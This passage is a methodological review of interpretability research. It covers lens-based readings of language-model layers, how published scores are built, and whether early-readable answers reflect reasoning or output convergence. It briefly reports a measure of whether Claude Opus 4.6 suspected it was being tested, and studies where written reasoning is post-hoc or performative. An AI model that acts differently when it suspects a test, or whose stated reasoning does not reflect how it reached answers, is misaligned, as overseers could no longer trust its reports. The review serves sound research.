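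When the words were unrelated, about six of the words the model had already read counted as present at a time in a search across many layers, compared with only one or two at a single layer. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's ability to store different concepts at different layers. That is plausible, but searching many layers also gives each word more chances to reach the top 25 by accident. The relevant comparison is with their control, words that never appear in the prompt.

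A score can also include distractors. To measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that a conversation was a test, the same researchers took the average log-probability that the J-lens gave to "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for a hundred unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". They then averaged the result over layers instead of taking a maximum. Subtracting unrelated words removes shifts that affect the whole vocabulary, but not false alarms from related topics. As the researchers point out, "fictional" may rank high because the conversation is about novels.

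Researchers can also correct the dataset-best score by choosing the best cell on half of the examples and reporting its score on the other half. The second half had no influence on the choice, so luck no longer inflates the result. In the 20-example case above, a cell that scored 30% would fall to about 10% on new examples. This method does not work for the per-example best, which picks a new cell for every example and so has no single cell to test on the other half.

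A cell chosen on one model may not suit another. When Brauer and colleagues repeated their analysis on a less compressed version of DeepSeek V3, the addends were about as readable as before, but the peak for the second one moved by up to four positions. A fixed-position score at the old peak could have dropped considerably, even though the number was just as readable nearby.

### How published scores are built

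Gurnee and colleagues use the most permissive form of the per-example best to test whether Claude models can follow an instruction to think about a concept while copying a sentence. They count a trial as positive if the concept ranks first at any layer and position. Without that instruction, the rate of positive trials was approximately zero, so searching across layers and positions produced almost no false positives by itself.

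In a further control, the prompt merely mentioned the concept, and the concept still ranked first somewhere on most trials. Instructing the model to focus on the concept increased that rate only modestly. A positive trial is therefore good evidence that the concept was readable, but weak evidence that the model was following the instruction.

In a related task, the model had to count the characters in each line. The researchers report *precision*, the share of the lens's top-ranked numbers that equal the true width. Wrong readings lower precision but don't affect the per-example best. If 39, 40, 41 and 43 each rank first at one cell and the true width is 40, the per-example best is 100% and the precision is 25%. For Claude Opus 4.5, precision ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how they phrased the instruction.

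Their comparison of the three lenses searched every layer at one chosen position. They call the share of intermediates that reach the top k at any of these layers *pass@k*. To avoid depending on one threshold, they plot pass@k against log k and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. If K is the largest threshold, an intermediate whose best rank is r contributes approximately

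1 − log r / log K

With K = 1,000, for example, a best rank of 1 contributes 1, a best rank of 10 contributes 0.67 and a best rank of 100 contributes 0.33. Moving from rank 10 to rank 1 therefore raises the score as much as moving from rank 100 to rank 10.

*The Jacobian lens* uses the same area, with the best rank over layers 1 to 23. On two-step questions in the small Qwen model, the area was 0.53 for the J-lens and 0.26 for the logit lens. An intermediate that ranks first at only one late layer contributes as much to this score as one that ranks first at every layer, so the page is wrong to interpret a higher value as a sign that a concept becomes readable earlier and at more layers. Comparing the lenses at each layer separately does give information about depth. At layer 17, the J-lens ranked the intermediate better than the logit lens did in 60% of cases, compared with 16% in the early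 layers.

The comparison between the R-lens and the J-lens averaged pass@10 over layers, so its score does depend on how many layers show the concept. With k = 10, L layers and one chosen position t*, it is

(1/L) Σ_l (1/N) Σ_i hit_i(t*, l)

If an intermediate reaches the top 10 at five layers out of 40 in every example, the average over layers is 12.5%, while pass@10 over any layer is 100%. The two figures are not comparable, although both are called pass@10. An advantage of averaging is that noise does not build up with the number of layers, because chance hits at 1% of cells still average to 1%. Averaging also gives a higher score to a lens in which a concept appears early and stays visible, which favors the R-lens.

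Brauer and colleagues use two kinds of score. For their maps of the dots, they compute at each cell the share of examples in which the top number token equals the true value. They show the whole map, so they don't have to pick a best cell, although readers will naturally look at the brightest one. They sometimes consider a number present even where the share is fairly low. In one analysis with 50 dots, they treat a position as holding an addend if they can decode the addend there in at least 15% of examples.

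Their decoding method sums each token's probability over all dots and the second half of the layers, after subtracting the token's average probability at each dot and layer across all examples. The subtraction removes tokens that always have high probability, such as formatting marks, but it can also remove useful numbers when the filler itself consists of numbers, as in "1 2 3 4 5". A value counts as found if it is among the two number tokens with the highest totals.

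For sums of two facts, an example counts as a success only if both addends are in the top two. With 25 dots, the first addend was in DeepSeek V3's top two in 80% of examples and the second in 48%, so both were there in at most 48%. Over all filler conditions, both were there in 35% of examples for DeepSeek V3 and 74% for Kimi K2, another large open model. Brauer and colleagues compute these rates only for questions that the model answered correctly.

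Brauer and colleagues also gave the 50 tokens with the highest totals to another language model and had it name the numbers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the rate for both addends in DeepSeek V3 rose from 35% to 82%. Nearly all of this gain disappeared when they kept only the numbers in the list, so the judge was relying on other tokens, such as the names of elements. When they instead replaced both addends with random numbers, the rate fell to 39%. They conclude that the judge selects among candidates in the list. That seems right for most of the gain, but the judge could apparently infer some of the missing values from the remaining words, since the rate stayed well above zero.

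### Choosing a single best layer

Researchers who look for directions instead of tokens face a similar problem. They often give the model two contrasting sets of texts, for example positive and negative in sentiment, measure how well a direction separates the sets at each layer, and keep the layer with the best separation. Henry (2026, *The Concept Allocation Zone*) objects that this layer shows where a concept is easiest to read, but not how the model arrived at the concept.

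Henry found that, across 35 models and seven concepts, separation often peaks at several depths. Reporting only the best layer keeps one peak and discards the rest, just as the dataset-best score keeps one cell. Some of the smaller peaks may be noise, since the method counts every region around a peak without a significance threshold. These results come from a revised version of the paper, which retracts some of the original claims.

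The best layer for reading a concept may also not be the best layer for intervening on it. Henry predicted that removing a concept's direction would have the most effect in the middle of the region where the concept forms, but the results did not support this. In some models the choice of layer made no difference, apparently because they encode the concept redundantly across layers.

### Scoring the output: the GPT-2 replication

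The choice of target matters as much as the choice of cells. For example, the failed attempt to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2 used the model's own next-token prediction as its target, and computed the median rank of that token at each layer for 60 prompts. This is a test of convergence to the local next token, and a lens could do badly on it while still finding intermediates.

The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small GPT-2 model and at 22 of 23 layers in the medium model. At the remaining layer, the two were one rank apart. When fitted on 150 text sequences, the J-lens had median ranks of 11,184, 12,717, 9,493, 3,596, 4,351, 1,756, 2,035, 457 and 405 at the first nine layers of the small model, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. It reached single digits only at the last layer, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43 throughout.

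Part of the gap came from how the J-lens was fitted. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the J-lens still did worse at every layer. The J-lens also predicted the next token poorly in Sonnet 4.5, but it recovered intermediates best there. The replication did not look for intermediates, so it does not show whether the J-lens can find them in GPT-2.

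It did test the tokens one to five places further on, which is closer to what the J-lens is for. At layer 9 of the small model, the J-lens scored 8 to 9 nats worse than the logit lens at every distance, a factor of several thousand in probability. This test still measures only how well the lens predicts upcoming text. If anything, the poor score is weak evidence against the worry that the J-lens mostly shows upcoming output, but a lens that showed only noise would also score poorly.

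The replication also checked whether common tokens were distorting the ranks. In its last step, GPT-2 adds a constant to each token's score, and this constant tends to be larger for common tokens (its correlation with the logarithm of token frequency is 0.66). Both lenses include it, so both tend to rank common tokens high whatever the vector contains. When the constant was removed, the target's median rank at the earliest layer went from 43 to 910 under the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the J-lens. Much of the logit lens's apparent success at that layer therefore had little to do with the prompt. Removing the constant did not change which lens ranked the target higher at any of the 11 layers, so token frequency does not explain why the J-lens did worse.

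Frequency did make one comparison misleading. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens's matrices, this reduced lens beat the logit lens at seven of 11 layers. However, its top token on all 60 prompts was always one of the same nine generic filler tokens. It scored well because tokens like commas and spaces are often close to the right prediction. A shuffled baseline, which pairs each prompt's readings with the next token from another prompt, would expose such a lens because its score would hardly change.

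## What does convergence to the output look like across the layers?

A best-position score shows that a concept was readable at some cell, but not whether that cell was in an early or late layer. The layer matters because the model's last vector at each position has to encode the next token, so some convergence to the output is certain. Researchers still have to find out at which layer it begins and what the vector encodes before then.

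### Three ranges of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, divide Sonnet 4.5's layers into three ranges, which they call sensory, workspace and motor by analogy with the brain. They sample 25 evenly spaced layers and number them from 0 to 100 by depth. They read these layers with the J-lens, which translates a vector by its average effect on present and later outputs. In the sensory range, up to about layer 38, the J-lens shows little that makes sense. In the workspace range, from there to about layer 92, it shows abstract concepts that often last over several positions. In the motor range, which covers the last few layers, it shows the local next token.

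Several measures change at about the same depths. The simplest is next-token agreement, the share of positions where the lens's top k tokens include the token the model predicts. It is near zero through most of the early layers, increases slightly at the start of the middle layers, then rises slowly before jumping in the last few layers.

Excess kurtosis measures whether a few tokens stand out from the rest. If z stands for the scores that the lens gives to the vocabulary at one cell, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

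average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution. If ten tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 score 20 standard deviations above the mean and the rest are normally distributed, it is about 15. In Sonnet 4.5, the excess kurtosis of the lens's scores stays near zero for the first third of the layers, then rises, and falls in the last few. A high value does not guarantee that the top tokens are meaningful, because a lens that always promoted the same few junk tokens would also score high.

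Persistence measures how often the same token ranks first at two nearby positions, compared with how often this happens after shuffling the positions. It is close to the shuffled level in the early layers, peaks in the middle layers and drops back in the final layers. Convergence to the output would produce this drop, because neighbouring positions usually have different next tokens, while a topic or task can stay the same over a whole sentence.

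The last measure compares the lens with itself at different layers and needs no prompt. For each layer l, Gurnee and colleagues compute the similarity between every pair of J-lens vectors, the directions that correspond to vocabulary tokens. With K_l for the centred matrix of these similarities, the agreement between layers l and m is

CKA(l, m) = ⟨K_l, K_m⟩ / (‖K_l‖ ‖K_m‖)

where ⟨K_l, K_m⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K_l‖ is the square root of ⟨K_l, K_l⟩. The value is 1 if the tokens have the same similarities to one another at both layers, even if all the vectors have rotated. The layers fall into an early block, a long middle block and a short late one. In some models the change is more gradual, and sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

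### Do the boundaries come from the lens?

All these measures depend on the J-lens, so its own properties could create some of the pattern. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) derives that the J-lens is biased toward directions along which a small change grows from layer to layer, stays roughly constant across token positions and acts consistently in different contexts. Some of the persistence in the middle layers may therefore reflect this bias toward steady content. The bias may also explain part of the drop at the end, where the J-lens comes close to the logit lens because few attention steps remain through which a vector could affect later positions.

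The quiet first third is also partly a matter of the lens, since the R-lens finds readable concepts much earlier in several open models. However, Gurnee and colleagues also tested the boundary at layer 38 in a way that does not use a lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries. An embedding is the vector with which a token enters the first layer. With e_A and e_B for the embeddings of the two country names, the input was

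(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They increased α from 0 to 1 and measured where the resulting vector h_α lay, at each layer, on the line between the vectors for the two unmixed inputs:

(h_α − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The value is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. Over 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, it rose smoothly with α in the early layers. From about layer 38 on, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them. The vector settles on one country at about the depth where the J-lens measures change, which is good evidence that the first boundary is a property of the model. The switch is about as sharp in all later layers, so the experiment gives no evidence about the second boundary, near layer 92.

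### A calculation and the next token at one position

The copying experiment shows how the contents of a single position can change with depth. Sonnet 4.5 silently computed 3² − 2 while copying a sentence, and the readings come from the token "ook" in the middle of "crookedly".

In the earlier readable layers, the top tokens were "arithmetic" and "math", which name the task. In later layers, they were "nine", then "seven" along with "answer" and "equals", and finally "edly", the next token to be copied.

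Nine is an intermediate, because 3² has to be worked out before 2 can be subtracted, and seven is the result. The model was not about to write "seven", and the calculation left no visible trace in its output probabilities. The only output the vector converged to was "edly". A researcher who saw only the readings from "arithmetic" to "seven" could easily mistake them for convergence to the output, because they get steadily closer to an answer, as the steps of a calculation can.

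When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, the layers before "orange" showed "fruit", but also "imagine", "thinking" and "imagery". The last three words describe the instruction and are not part of the copied sentence. Both examples are single prompts that the researchers chose to illustrate the effect, so they show that such a sequence can occur, but not how often.

They also do not show when the model first had "edly" available. Copying the end of a word is easy, so the vector may have contained that information many layers earlier in a form that the J-lens ranks low. The switch at the end marks when the next token starts to dominate the reading.

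### Naming a sport

In another experiment, the model's next token was the concept it had been asked to think of. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. At the colon just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens at the last layer of the middle range, and the model then answered "Soccer".

They repeated this for 14 categories, including languages, countries and animals. In each category they ranked ten candidate answers twice, once by J-lens score and once by the model's output score. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between these rankings was typically high, and it increased over three layers of the middle range.

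This increase is what we would expect from convergence to the next token. But part of it is unavoidable, because the J-lens's map approaches the identity near its target layer, so its reading there is nearly the same as the model's own final step. The increase is also consistent with the model selecting soccer much earlier and retaining it until the answer. At the colon, the selected sport, the next token and the eventual answer are all the same word, so no reading there can distinguish them.

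The representation clearly affects the model's answer. When the researchers swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction at every position, the model answered "Rugby". Across the categories, replacements from outside the model's ten most likely outputs reached its top five in 88% of trials. But this intervention doesn't distinguish a stored choice from an early version of the output either, because both would have this effect.

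An upcoming output can also be readable well before the last layers. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before picking one of four lettered options. The researchers took readings just before the reasoning first mentioned an option that the model did not finally choose. At layer 14 of 28, a trained classifier identified the option about to be mentioned in 84% of cases and the final choice in only 28%. At layer 21, the figures were 79% and 30%. The classifier may have relied on cues that merely correlate with the coming letter, so this does not prove that the model had settled on that letter by layer 14. Still, we can't assume that a reading from the middle layers reflects an intermediate reasoning step.

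### How early do models commit to an answer?

Other studies from 2026 look for the depth at which a model settles on its answer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave multiple-choice questions to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 questions from each of four datasets. At the end of the prompt, where the next token is the letter of the answer, they ranked the four option letters with the logit lens. With R_l for the average rank, at layer l, of the option that the model finally picks, the hard decision layer is the one with the largest drop:

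the l that maximizes R_(l−1) − R_l

Some layer always has the largest drop in average rank, so the size of that drop matters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the drop was very large in Qwen3-4B. The average rank fell from 2.42 to 1.01 at layer 25 of 36, and accuracy rose from 26%, about chance, to 87%, close to the final 86%. The change was less complete in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy rose from 24% to 63% at layer 18 of 32 and reached 80% only at the end.

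The hard decision layer came at 56% of the depth in Llama, 62.5% in Mistral-7B, 69% in Qwen and 80% in Granite-3.3-2B. Mistral and Qwen had the same hard decision layer on all datasets, but on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it moved from layer 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was already 45% before its hard decision layer, so not every model goes from guessing to an answer in a single step.

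These results show a letter becoming readable, but they may not show the model making a decision. A model could identify the right option by its content at an earlier layer and only later translate it into a letter, and a ranking of four letters would miss the first step. Changing the option labels from letters to Roman numerals lowered Qwen's accuracy at layer 25 from 70% to 57% on one dataset, although its final accuracy rose slightly. In preliminary tests on written solutions to maths problems, Qwen's top token also tended to settle around layer 25, whichever token of the solution the researchers examined. That would fit with next tokens in general becoming readable to the logit lens around that layer.

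How early the model's eventual prediction appears depends heavily on the lens used. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The tuned lens ranked the eventual prediction first at 20 to 33% of positions at the first layer, while the logit lens did so at about 1% in the early layers. In the middle layers, the tuned lens reached about 56% and the logit lens only 3 to 10%. The logit lens rose to 30 to 50% near the final layer.

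Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the prediction is present in early layers, but in a form that the unembedding cannot decode. However, some of the lens's success in those layers probably comes from its training, because a trained map can learn which words tend to follow the current token.

They also used the trained maps to divide the network into phases. For each layer, they found the directions that the map changes most and measured how far these directions turn from one layer to the next. In the first phase, *seeding*, which takes up about 20% of the depth, the model gathers several candidates for the next token. In the second, *overriding*, about 59%, one candidate gains on the rest. In the third, *focal convergence*, about 21%, large changes along a few directions put the leading candidate into the form that the unembedding can decode. Deeper models have a longer second phase, while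 the other two keep roughly the same number of layers.

The method looks for exactly one boundary in each half of the network, so the number of phases is less informative than it seems. The stability of the boundaries under different settings is better evidence. Lombardo and colleagues point out that their interpretation of the phases rests on correlations, not interventions.

In their middle phase, possible next tokens compete, whereas the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5 contain concepts that are mostly not next tokens. Both descriptions could be right, because one vector can carry both kinds of content. The tuned lens is better at finding next tokens, and the J-lens is better at finding words like "nine" at "ook", so each description of the middle layers matches what its method detects best.

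### Difficulty and training move the depth

If an answer appears at the layer where the model works it out, answers to harder questions should appear in later layers. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* with short stories about families. In one, Michael has a son, John, whose sister is Elizabeth, and the model has to complete a final sentence about how Elizabeth is related to Michael (the answer is "daughter"). The stories required between two and ten steps, and the researchers applied the logit lens at the last token in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

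Words for family relations became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, their readability began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories, but in several larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it rose several layers earlier for easy stories. This is limited evidence that the larger models need more layers for longer chains.

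Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story, then copied a single vector from the model's run on the original story into its run on the altered one. They measured how far each copy restored the original prediction to trace information about that relation through the network. In longer stories, the information left the relation's position at earlier layers. Models seem to start combining facts at earlier layers when there are more of them, even though the answer appears at later layers.

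Training can shift these depths even when the task stays the same. Fully fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia models on the answer words made family relations readable at much earlier layers. Fine-tuning only the attention matrices left them readable at about the original depth. Both kinds of model learned to solve the stories. The layer at which an answer becomes readable therefore depends both on when the model finds the answer and on how closely training has aligned the earlier layers with the unembedding.

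### Answers that later layers remove

Convergence can displace what was present in earlier layers. In almost all the models Curth and colleagues studied, the total probability of family words fell in the final layers. On ten-step stories, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers but in only 10% at the last layer, where its top token was often a blank made of underscores. Curth and colleagues suspect this is partly because they did not use the prompt format the model was trained on.

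In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in a simpler task. They asked Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models how often a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the models did little better. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

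The researchers then trained linear classifiers to recover the count from the vectors and tested them on words outside the training set. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80% at most layers. The classifiers could still recover the correct count when the model's answer was wrong. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B dropped substantially and was consistently below 80%.

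To see where the answer was lost, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers and followed the gap

P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer)

The gap widened mainly in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last multilayer perceptron added about 4 percentage points, the last attention heads 9 and the last multilayer perceptron 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last multilayer perceptron accounted for nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points. The pattern was similar in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in models trained to follow instructions.

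Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the correct count and then suppress it. The suppression claim has fair support, though the gap also widens if the last layers promote "1" without acting against the correct count. The claim that the models compute the count is more doubtful. If a vector encodes which letters a word contains, a linear classifier may be able to add them up even if the model hasn't. The classifier's results also don't show whether the correct count ever ranked high in a lens at the answer position.

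*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that, on factual questions, models often fail to give an answer that three different reading methods can find in their intermediate layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the vectors during generation produced the right first token in 85% of the failures, but the full right answer in only 38%.

### Why a late reading is not proof of convergence

Only later layers can use a representation, so its depth limits what it can do. But we can't infer its purpose from its depth. In the copying experiment, "seven" appeared in late layers, although the model never wrote it. An intermediate result can also appear late if the calculation is long. In Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the arithmetic steps reach the top of the ranking only after two-thirds of the model's depth.

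There is no standard depth at which the residual stream converges to the output. Estimates range from just over halfway through the network to its last tenth, and they vary with the model, the lens, the difficulty of the question and the form of the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the probability of the answer often rises sharply near the final layers of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 models. Removing the answer's direction changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases in one 32-billion-parameter model, with the strongest effect in late layers, but the results did not support a rule for all tasks.

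Reading a concept in the late layers is good evidence of convergence only if the concept is also the token the model produces at that position. In the running example about tungsten and carbon, the sum 80 appears at the dots only in the last layers, but it doesn't meet this condition because the next token at most of those positions is another dot.

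## What if the concept is the answer itself, or a word planned for later?

In the running example, the intermediate 74 differs from the answer, but a reading of 80 could be either a stored sum or an early version of the output. When the concept is the same as the answer, we can distinguish these possibilities only by where the concept appears and what depends on it.

### Answers that appear before the reasoning

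Step-by-step reasoning is a good setting for this problem because it puts many tokens between the question and the answer. Attention is causal, so the vectors at the question's tokens can't depend on reasoning that the model writes afterwards. If the answer is readable from those vectors, the model got it from the question alone.

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) looked for such answers in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model with 34 layers. They asked it, for example, for the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House is. At the question mark, the J-lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 and the logit lens did so from layer 27, well before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning. They chose a landmark outside the capital so that the lens could not just be showing the landmark's own city.

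They then asked 400 questions of four types and kept the 258 that the model answered correctly. Retrieval questions need one fact. Multi-hop questions need two, such as a celebrity's birth country and that country's currency. Serial questions require several steps of deduction or tracking a changing situation, and ordering puzzles require arranging objects from clues. The researchers counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer of any token before the reasoning. As a control, they ran the same search for a plausible wrong answer, such as Lisbon when the correct answer was Madrid. If a question had several plausible wrong answers, they used the one that ranked highest.

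| Question type | Correctly answered | Answer ranked first (logit lens) | Answer ranked first (J-lens) | Wrong answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

This score takes the best result for each example, so chance hits can inflate it. But the wrong answers went through the same search, and for the first three types they rarely came first, so the lenses were showing the model's answer and not just the kind of word the question calls for. In the ordering puzzles, a wrong answer came first more often than the right one, so the model apparently works out the order only while it writes.

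The model has not necessarily committed to its answer when the answer is readable, because one favourable cell is enough to count and other cells may favour other candidates. The answer is also a plausible next word after a question mark and at the last tokens of the prompt, where a model without instructions to reason would reply immediately. "Canberra" at the question mark could therefore partly be a draft of an immediate reply that the model then doesn't give. Nearly as many early answers were readable with the logit lens as with the J-lens, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

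Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this experiment, and they point out that it doesn't show whether the model uses the early answer. It also doesn't show whether the written steps matter, since the model could copy the early answer at the end or work out the same answer again from those steps.

### Can the written steps still change the answer?

Removing the reasoning is a direct way to find out. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They first decoded the final answer from the last token before the reasoning, using the difference between the average vectors for "yes" and "no" as a direction. They scored the direction by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example (0.5 is chance). The AUC was at least 0.98 for spotting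 anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether statements about sports are plausible, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written reasoning usually improved accuracy most.

When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of correct answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The answers mostly didn't depend on the text. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake implying the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. So written reasoning can change an answer even when that answer can be decoded in advance and the model can produce it without the reasoning.

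The models had to reply with A or B, and the letters were randomly assigned to "yes" and "no", so the decoded "yes" or "no" was not yet the output. Cox and colleagues suggest that their directions represent general concepts such as "impossible", which determine the answer when combined with the question. If so, the decoded content can be seen as both the answer and an intermediate step, since the model still has to turn it into a letter.

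An early answer can also differ from the final one. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's vectors. Just before the model answered, the oracle read "walk" in 15 of 22 responses (68%), compared with 17% of readings from unrelated prompts. It read "walk" in five of the six responses that went on to say "drive". Those five readings can't reflect convergence to the eventual answer, and they suggest that the model sometimes changes its answer very late.

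The sample is small, and the oracle is sensitive to wording. In a check on responses that recommended walking, Jo gave the oracle vectors from the answer itself. It identified the answer in 11 of 16 cases when the question named both options, but only 2 of 16 when the question was open-ended.

How early the answer appears depends partly on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large models that write long reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut the reasoning off at different points and made the model answer immediately. They also trained probes that combine the vectors of all the tokens up to each point. On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, both methods predicted the final answer well from the beginning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both began near chance and improved gradually.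 Probes that read a single token did little better than chance, so no single position in these models reliably held the final answer in a form that a linear probe could read.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They cut the reasoning after each sentence and forced an answer. With p_i for the model's confidence in its answer after sentence i, the commitment boundary is

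the i that maximizes p_i − p_(i−1)

They kept only questions where the reasoning clearly helped. In gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, the largest increase in confidence was a median of 4.6 times the second-largest, so the rise was usually abrupt. The boundary came after 43 to 68% of the reasoning in this model but after 13 to 23% in a Gemma 4 model. Before the boundary, models were often confident in a different answer for a while, which is another reason not to treat every readable answer as final.

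To test whether the steps mattered, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems. Changing 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, with the rest of the reasoning cut off, left the answer intact in 61% of runs. Changing 20% of the numbers after the boundary left it intact in 95%. When they changed half of the numbers, the answer stayed intact in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

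Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little to no influence on the answer. That is slightly too strong, since heavy changes to those steps still altered more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison also favours their conclusion, because a model with corrupted later steps could still use the intact earlier ones. But the difference is large, which is good evidence that much of the text after the boundary is unnecessary.

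Written steps matter much more when the model can't recall the answer. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3 models chains of two to six lookups among made-up names. At the tokens where the model wrote the result of one step, they inserted vectors from a run in which that step had a different result. In Qwen3-4B, the final answer changed to the one implied by the inserted result in 77% of cases, compared with 11% when they inserted the same vectors at random positions. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate was 55% overall, falling from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six.

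This test is stricter than measuring a loss of confidence because it requires predicting the new answer. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026), for example, replaces the vectors at the reasoning positions with vectors from a run without reasoning and measures how far the answer's probability falls. A fall shows that those positions matter, but not that a particular step supplied particular content. The lookup result is also consistent with the ordering puzzles, where no early answer was readable. In both tasks, the model has to combine facts given only in the prompt.

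### A planned word that shapes earlier words

These studies all test whether an early answer persists to the end, but a model may also use that answer before then. In the couplet from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, "fight" was readable at the start of the second line, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light" in the residual stream. This changed the next word, partway through the line, from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light".

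The model planned to output "fight" and also used it to choose an earlier word. "Fight" was therefore both scratchpad content and future output, so the two explanations this report compares can both be true. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* likewise interprets the result as the model working out which word would naturally come before the planned one. But the couplet is a single example, and the swap covered every position, including the one where the model chose "coming". The swap shows that the model's choice of words depends on the planned rhyme, but not that the copy at the start of the line was the one that mattered.

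Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define two conditions for planning. In *forward planning*, a representation of a word causes the model to output that word at least two tokens later. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to write a context that the word fits. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may already represent "Austin" at "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from answering "Austin". That would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" anyway. Decoding a future word doesn't establish either condition, because a probe could predict every future token of a model that always outputs the same word.

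The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple test of backward planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest chose "an" reliably. When Hanna and Ameisen set the internal features for the planned noun to zero, "an" became less likely. Multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the model had failed. The effect mostly disappeared when they stopped other features from responding, so the "accountant" feature promotes "an" mainly through other features. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering 23 models toward a different noun also changed the article before it.

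Evidence for longer-range planning is weaker in small open models. When the same Qwen-3 models completed couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance but rarely chose the earlier words to fit it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested a 2025 finding by Lindsey and colleagues about Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one poem, changing the planned rhyme worked only at the preceding line break. Across 25 poems, inserting a planned word made Haiku end the line with it 70% of the time.

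Jacopin found no such effect at the line break in four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of 720 lines, the inserted word became the first word of the line 703 times, and the rhyme stayed the same. Jacopin identified the features by the words they promote, which could miss a plan in another form. But only 11 of 1,260 rhymes changed when Jacopin replaced the whole vector at the line break, at every layer, with the one from a poem with a different rhyme. Four changed without the replacement. Planning at the line break may need a larger model, or these models may keep the rhyme at other positions.

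### What can still separate the readings

It helps somewhat if the answer is readable many tokens before it appears, because convergence to the next token can't explain that. This argument fails wherever the answer is itself a plausible next token, as at the question mark before "Canberra". A similar problem arose when Jacopin inserted a word as a plan for the end of a line and it affected the very next token instead. Finding a concept early also doesn't show that the model will use it.

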